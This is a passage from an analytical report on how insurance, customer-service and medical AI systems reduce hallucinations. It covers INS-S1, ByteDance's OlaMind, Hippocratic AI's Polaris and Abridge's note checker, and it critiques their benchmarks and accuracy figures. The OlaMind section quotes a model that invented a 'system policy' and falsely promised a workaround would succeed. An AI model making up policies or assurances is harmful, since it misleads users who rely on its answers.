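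These two comparisons used different models, tasks and graders, so the gap between them doesn't measure HHEM's error. The starting points also differed, because the Qwen3 model in the business test had already learned from the company's own examples. That probably removed some of the errors that INS-S1's training would otherwise have prevented. The business test is therefore more useful to a company deciding whether to build a specialised insurance model, since it would fine-tune a general model anyway.

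The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper doesn't give the number of queries. Reliably detecting a difference of 2.89 points would take about 1,500 answers from each model, or fewer if both answered the same questions. If both preference percentages include ties, reviewers preferred INS-S1's answer in 49.6% of comparisons and the general model's in 40.7%, and the remaining 9.7% were ties.

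INS-S1's best-known results also come from three different models. The data comparison used a model with 14 billion parameters, the HHEM test one with 32 billion and the business test one with 235 billion. These results therefore can't be used to work out how much each stage contributed to the final 92.47%.

### ByteDance's OlaMind

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reported a hallucination rate after each stage of training. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes OlaMind, a model that learns from the company's best support staff and then goes through two rounds of reinforcement learning. Only the second round penalises hallucinations. The table shows results on the company's own benchmark, with dialogue quality scored from 1 to 5.

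| Stage | Hallucination rate | Dialogue quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.7% | 3.28 |
| First fine-tuning | 43.9% | 3.81 |
| First reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 4.25 |
| New fine-tuning on the improved model's answers | 38.6% | 3.85 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 4.03 |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 16.5% | 3.61 |

Fine-tuning made the model sound more like a good support worker but nearly doubled its hallucination rate. After the first round of reinforcement learning, when a user asked about a missing "Gold Coins" section of the app, the model invented a "system policy" to explain its absence and promised that a workaround would succeed. The second round halved the hallucination rate, but most of that drop only reversed the earlier increase, and the rate ended 4 points below where it started.

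The second round's reward gives up to one point each for dialogue quality, policy compliance, correct use of tools and meeting a checklist written for the specific question. It subtracts three points for a hallucination. Without this penalty, the final hallucination rate was 32.7% according to the paper's table and 27.7% according to its text. Both figures are well above the 19.7% reached with the penalty, which suggests that the other rewards don't prevent hallucinations on their own.

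A specially trained judge decides when to apply the penalty. It agreed with human experts on 82.6% of 5,000 cases, so it sometimes deducts three points from a sound reply. To improve the judge, ByteDance has people confirm or reject each flag the judge raises. General-purpose models check the replies that the judge accepts, and the company discards any on which they disagree. People therefore don't review the hallucinations that the judge missed, which makes it hard for the judge to learn from them.

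As with HHEM, the judge that supplies the reward also seems to grade the benchmark. ByteDance has some independent evidence from people who check a sample of live conversations every day and find hallucinations in under 10% of them. The benchmark rate is higher, at 19.7%, as expected, because the benchmark consists of conversations in which problems had already occurred. Gao and colleagues don't give the live rate for the system that OlaMind replaced.

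In live tests, ByteDance randomly divided users between OlaMind and its existing system, which also used a language model. The share of conversations that users marked as resolved rose by 28.92% in community support and 18.42% in livestream support. The share passed to staff fell by 6.08% and 7.12%, respectively. The paper doesn't include the underlying rates or specify whether these changes are relative or in percentage points.

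The model from the first fine-tuning stage also resolved 11.79% more conversations in community support than the existing system, but it hallucinated in 43.9% of cases on the benchmark, more than twice as often as the final version. Users can mark a conversation as resolved before they find out the answer was wrong, so a company that tracks only resolutions could easily release a model like this one.

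## Complete systems in medicine

The American companies Hippocratic AI and Abridge apply language models to medical conversations. Hippocratic AI's system, Polaris, phones patients, who hear each reply almost as soon as the model writes it, so the system has to prevent most errors before it speaks. Abridge's software drafts the note of a visit, and the clinician who saw the patient reads the draft before it enters the medical record, so Abridge can also run slow checks on every note.

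### How Polaris handles a call

The first version, which Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues describe in *Polaris* (2024), handled tasks that don't involve diagnosis, such as reviewing medication, explaining laboratory results and preparing patients for a colonoscopy. One main model with 70 to 100 billion parameters generated everything the system said. Specialist models of similar size monitored the conversation and supplied the main model with information.

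| Specialist | What it relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | The patient's prescriptions and drug tables approved by physicians | A patient with kidney disease takes ibuprofen |
| Laboratory values | Normal ranges for the patient's age and sex, and earlier results | A woman's haemoglobin of 16 is above the normal range |
| Policy | Documents from the patient's hospital and insurer | A patient asks for several months of medication at once |
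| Human intervention | A set list of follow-up questions for each symptom | A patient says that her neck really hurts |

Each time the patient speaks, the system takes four steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the patient's words into text.
2. The specialists read the conversation and return their findings in fixed fields, such as the name of a drug and whether the dose is "correct", "high" or "low".
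3. Ordinary code turns these findings into short instructions and adds them to the main model's prompt.
4. The main model writes a reply, and speech software reads it aloud.

Suppose a patient says he takes 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. That adds up to 4,800 mg, which exceeds the medication specialist's limit of 3,200 mg. When the specialist detects this, the main model offers to transfer him to a nurse.

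This division of labour addresses errors in applying facts as well as gaps in knowledge. When a woman asked GPT-4 whether a haemoglobin of 16 was normal, it answered yes and then gave the normal range for women as 12 to 15.5. In Polaris, the laboratory specialist model compares the result with the range before the main model writes its reply.

The system also uses retrieval and structural constraints. For policy questions, one model rewrites the patient's question and another fetches the three most similar passages from that hospital's database. The system keeps the patient's medical details out of the main model's prompt until the person on the line has confirmed their identity, so the model can't reveal those details to a stranger.

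In the procedure Mukherjee and colleagues list, the specialists finish before the main model writes its reply, so nothing checks the reply itself, although the paper describes the specialists as double-checking the main model. In one answer shown in the paper, Polaris advises a patient with kidney disease to limit each meal to 450 calories and 135 grams of fat, but that much fat contains about 1,200 calories. The right limit was probably 135 calories from fat, which is 30% of 450. No later layer caught the mistake, whichever model made it.

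All the models also read the same transcript, so a misheard drug name can mislead them all. The best protection is to ask the patient. In a company post also titled *Polaris*, Mukherjee and Gamble (2024) describe a patient who takes "Benadodril". No such drug exists, but Benadryl, an allergy medicine, and benazepril, a blood pressure medicine, both sound like it. The medication specialist has the main model ask which one the patient means, and only then checks the dose.

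### How Hippocratic AI trained the main model

The company first trained the model on medical text, including care plans, regulations, manuals and drug databases, and then trained it to follow complex instructions. Finally, it used conversations between registered nurses and actors playing fictional patients to train the model to predict what the nurse would say next.

In the third stage, the main model learned to work with the specialists, whose instructions now appeared in its prompt. These instructions can conflict. When a patient reported a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blamed it on miso soup, the laboratory specialist supplied the normal ranges, while the intervention specialist's instruction was to tell the patient that the care team would be informed of the reading. Physicians and nurses labelled the best response to such cases, and the model learned to prioritize the intervention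 specialist's instructions. It also trained on its own replies, because in a real call it has to continue from those rather than from a nurse's.

Finally, nurses ranked several possible replies, first by medical safety and accuracy, and the company used these rankings for reinforcement learning. This feedback is better than ordinary preference data because the nurses could judge the replies against the specialists' instructions, and because the company discarded pairs in which even the better reply was unacceptable. Discarding those pairs avoids rewarding the less bad of two errors.

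But when nurses rewrote a bad reply, they still had to follow the specialists' instructions. This probably taught the main model to follow those instructions even when they are wrong, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms from the specialists are a problem. They don't report error rates for the separate stages, so it is unclear whether training on nurses' conversations increased hallucination, as training on the best support staff did at ByteDance.

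### Tests with nurses and physicians

More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians played patients in calls with Polaris. Sixty of the nurses also had calls with human nurses, who worked from the same patient histories and list of goals. After each call, the person playing the patient rated the medical advice.

| Worst result of the advice | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians | Human nurses, rated by nurses |
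|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 96.94% | 96.20% | 81.16% |
| Incorrect but harmless | 1.74% | 2.19% | 14.72% |
| Minor harm | 1.28% | 1.46% | 4.12% |
| Severe harm | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0% |

By this measure, Polaris gave incorrect advice in 3% to 4% of calls and the human nurses in 19%. The two figures for severe harm probably represent one call each. The human nurses had none, but they took part in far fewer calls, so this doesn't show that they were safer.

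The raters knew when they were talking to an AI, which may have affected their judgment in either direction. They could also miss a subtle error, such as a slightly wrong laboratory range, if they didn't know the right value. The company excluded raters whose first calls lasted fewer than 20 turns, and some of those calls may have been short because they went badly. The ratings cover all incorrect advice, not just hallucinations.

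A second test gave each system prepared situations that call for one specialist's skill, and reviewers marked the responses.

| Task | LLaMA-2 70B | GPT-4 | Polaris | Human nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a laboratory value with its normal range | 48% | 78% | 96% | 94% |
| Checking a prescribed dose | 72% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotting an over-the-counter drug unsuitable for the patient | 31% | 56% | 89% | 46% |
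| Spotting an overdose of an over-the-counter drug | 9% | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Recommending a dish from a restaurant chain's menu | 2% | 28% | 74% | not tested |
| Answering a policy question | 18% | 36% | 86% | not tested |

GPT-4 did slightly better than Polaris at checking prescribed doses. Polaris had its largest lead on questions that depended on reference material, such as drug labels, menus and hospital policies. GPT-4 got most of the policy questions wrong even though its prompt contained the necessary information. For the other tasks, the paper doesn't mention giving GPT-4 the drug tables or menus, so part of Polaris's lead may come from its data rather than its use of several models. Polaris still missed 18% of the overdoses.

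### Whether any test isolates the specialists

Neither of these tests measures the effect of each layer separately. Polaris differed from GPT-4 in its main model, training, reference data and specialists, and Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test the main model on its own.

Hippocratic AI designed a later benchmark to fill this gap. According to the company's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, the benchmark scores both the full 2026 system, which has 31 supporting models, and the main model alone on the same cases. Because this comparison removes all the supporting models at once, it can't show which of them are worth keeping. It may also exaggerate their value. If the company trained the newer main model as it trained the first, that model was trained to work with instructions from supporting models, and one trained to work alone might do better without them. An average task has about 160 cases,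 so a difference of five percentage points would represent only eight answers.

Hippocratic AI's product page, *Polaris 5.0*, reports drug safety accuracy of 87.19% for version 4.0 and 99.95% for version 5.0. The benchmark's description lists version 4.0 only as a main model. If 87.19% is the score for that model alone and 99.95% is for the full newer system, the comparison combines the effects of using a better model and adding specialists.

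The same page gives 99.75% accuracy for recognising symptoms that need a clinician, up from 95.56%. That test used 3,400 call transcripts, each labelled by three nurses, so the newer system got about eight or nine wrong. A hospital would want to know how many of those errors were missed emergencies, such as strokes, and how many were needless transfers, but an accuracy figure doesn't separate them.

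### What the company's accuracy figures measure

Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* reports a "clinical accuracy" of 96.79% for Polaris 1.0, 98.75% for 2.0 and 99.38% for 3.0, but doesn't define the term. The first figure probably comes from the 2024 test, whose percentages fit 685 calls rated by physicians and about 2,800 rated by nurses. Combining the two groups gives 96.8% of calls with nothing incorrect. If so, clinical accuracy originally meant the share of calls without any wrong advice, and the error rate fell from 3.21% of calls to 1.25% and then 0.62%.

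The unit being scored may have changed since then. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* describes more than 725,000 test calls in which clinicians scored "every response" as correct, wrong but harmless, or a cause of minor, severe or fatal harm. If 99.38% is the share of correct responses and errors are independent, about 17% of calls with 30 responses would contain an error (1 − 0.9938^30), compared with 0.62% if it is the share of correct calls.

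Hippocratic AI cites 307,038 test calls alongside the 99.38% accuracy figure, but by its own account, accuracy rose from about 80% during that testing. The calls therefore include earlier versions and can't be the denominator for version 3.0 alone. The company also uses "accuracy" for a different kind of test. For its *Polaris 2.0* benchmark, a language model played the patient and raised prepared situations, and nurses marked each response as correct or incorrect. Scores from such a test can't be added to the series of clinical accuracy figures.

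In a later press release, Hippocratic AI cites a clinical accuracy of 99.90% and "0.00% severe harm" alongside 180 million patient interactions. Clinicians can't have graded that many calls, so the two rates presumably come from test calls. If they did apply to the live interactions, 180,000 would contain an error and up to 9,000 could involve severe harm, since any rate below 0.005% rounds to 0.00%.

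The current version, Polaris 6 Ultra, was released in November 2026. It has a main model with 671 billion parameters, 30 specialists and 142 monitors for live calls, as Pennic reports in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (2026). According to its published results, misheard medications or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls, or from about 33 cases to 6, in 2,778 real calls that clinicians reviewed. The new speech recognition uses the patient's medical record and the conversation so far, which can help it choose between two drugs that sound alike. This reduces errors that would otherwise reach every specialist, but the result doesn't measure whether the advice was right.

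### How Abridge corrects a draft note

Abridge records a visit, transcribes it and has language models draft the note. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* explains how the company then looks for unsupported claims, with an example in which a doctor asks a patient about medication for depression. The patient says that he has taken something for about two years, "Prozac I think", and a moment later corrects this to Lexapro. The first draft says that he has been taking Prozac. The claim then goes through these steps:

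1. A detector compares the claim with the transcript and the patient's record. It rates how well they support the claim and writes out its reasoning, which here notes that the patient corrected himself.
2. A second system reads the claim and the reasoning. It can correct the claim, delete it, or decide that the detector raised a false alarm. Here it replaces "Prozac" with "Lexapro".
3. The clinician reviews the revised draft. A feature called Linked Evidence displays the evidence behind the AI-generated text, so the clinician doesn't have to search the whole transcript.
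4. The clinician makes any further changes and enters the note into the record.

A check that only looked for the word "Prozac" in the transcript would have passed the first draft, so the detector has to recognize when a later sentence corrects an earlier one. Deleting the false claim would also have removed the fact that the patient takes an antidepressant, which another doctor may need to know before prescribing something else. If the speech recognition had missed the patient's correction, the detector would have marked the draft as fully supported, and only the clinician, who was in the room, could have noticed the error.

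### Degrees of support and severity

Abridge uses five levels of support for claims in medical notes. Simply dividing claims into supported and unsupported works badly there, because clinicians routinely write down conclusions that nobody said aloud. The table gives a possible claim at each level for a patient who says that she takes metformin, has regular tests of her HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) and had chest pain on the stairs last week.

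| Level of support | Claim in the note |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | She takes metformin |
| Reasonable inference | She has diabetes |
| Questionable inference | She has angina |
| Unmentioned | She has no drug allergies |
| Contradiction | She denies chest pain |

An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would confidently draw it from the transcript alone, and questionable if other explanations are also plausible. The boundary is uncertain even in Abridge's own example, the basis for the second row, because doctors sometimes prescribe metformin for prediabetes.

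A separate scale rates the harm a claim without direct support could do if nobody corrected it. Major errors would probably worsen care or have a real chance of causing substantial harm. Moderate errors could plausibly affect care but are unlikely to do substantial harm, and minimal errors have little or no effect. Abridge considers subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, especially serious because readers are less likely to notice them.

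The two scales can rank the same errors differently. A note that contradicts the patient about where she went on holiday is probably harmless, while an unsupported "no drug allergies" contradicts nothing she said but could lead to a dangerous prescription. A hospital that counted only contradictions would miss the allergy error.

### What Abridge's 97% leaves out

Abridge trained its detector on more than 50,000 examples and tested it on a benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic medical encounters. The detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-4o caught 82%. Abridge concludes that GPT-4o misses six times as many (18% versus 3%), though because of rounding the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to about 7. The difference sounds much smaller when stated in terms of claims caught, since Abridge's detector catches 18% more than GPT-4o.

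The comparison probably favors Abridge. The company built both the detector and the benchmark, and it made the benchmark's unsupported claims by altering realistic ones. A detector trained on similar examples may do worse on the errors that note-writing models actually make. Abridge doesn't describe the prompt it gave GPT-4o, and changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's recall on RAGTruth from 68% to 83%. OpenAI has also released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence of how a current general-purpose model would compare.

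Abridge doesn't report a false alarm rate either. Most claims in a note are probably sound, so even a low rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. The second system can dismiss these false alarms, but if it deletes a true claim instead, the note may lose a symptom or an allergy. A detector that only checks the claims in a draft can't detect omissions.

The most important figure Abridge leaves out is the error rate in finished notes, which depends on how many errors are corrected as well as how many are detected. In the small test of Microsoft's service with a human reviewer, the rewriter fixed 10 of the 15 errors that the service had correctly flagged. If Abridge's second system also fixed two-thirds of the errors it received, about 35% of the original unsupported claims would remain with Abridge's detector and 45% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o misses six times as many errors as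 Abridge's detector, but only about 1.3 times as many would remain after correction.

The clinician's review matters as much as the software. Suppose each first draft contains one unsupported claim and 35% of these claims survive the automatic steps. About 18 errors per 100 notes enter the record if clinicians catch half of the remaining claims, and fewer than 4 if they catch 90%. A hospital can estimate its own rate of errors in signed notes by having someone compare a random sample with the recordings. It can measure how many errors its clinicians catch by asking them to review practice notes that contain known errors.

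### Why a call and a note need different layers

Polaris has very little time to check its answers. Hippocratic AI considers a model too slow for telephone calls if the patient waits more than three seconds for the first sound. This rules out the slower reasoning models it tested for comparison, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Polaris 6 Ultra saves time by planning its next sentence while the patient is listening to the current one. It logs these plans for clinicians to review later. Because the patient has already heard the sentence by then, the review can only help prevent future errors.

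Because a note isn't needed until the conversation is over, Abridge's detector can read the whole conversation before it judges a claim. If a patient says "Prozac I think" and then corrects it to Lexapro, the detector can use the correction. Polaris has to reply during the conversation, using only what has been said so far. If the patient pauses before correcting himself, it may respond about the wrong drug.

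During a live call, the system can resolve a doubt by asking the patient. It can repeat a number back, have the patient spell a drug's name, or ask whether a blood sugar reading came before or after a meal. By the time Abridge's software drafts a note, the patient may have gone home, so if the transcript is unclear, the software should leave the question open for the clinician instead of choosing the more likely answer.

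The two systems also rely on people differently. A clinician who was present at the visit reviews every Abridge note and may catch errors that the detector misses. A nurse joins a Polaris call only if the system escalates it, so if the system misses a symptom, a human might not hear about it until later, if at all. High recall is therefore critical for Polaris's escalation models. This risk also explains why Hippocratic AI limits the system's tasks in advance. Its agents don't diagnose or prescribe, and they don't handle hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two.

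Polaris also writes a summary of each call for the patient's care team, including the medicines the patient reported and any readings. Like an Abridge note, this summary can go through a slower check. But the care team wasn't on the call and can't recognise a misheard dose from memory, so they need the transcript or recording beside the summary even more than Abridge's clinicians do.
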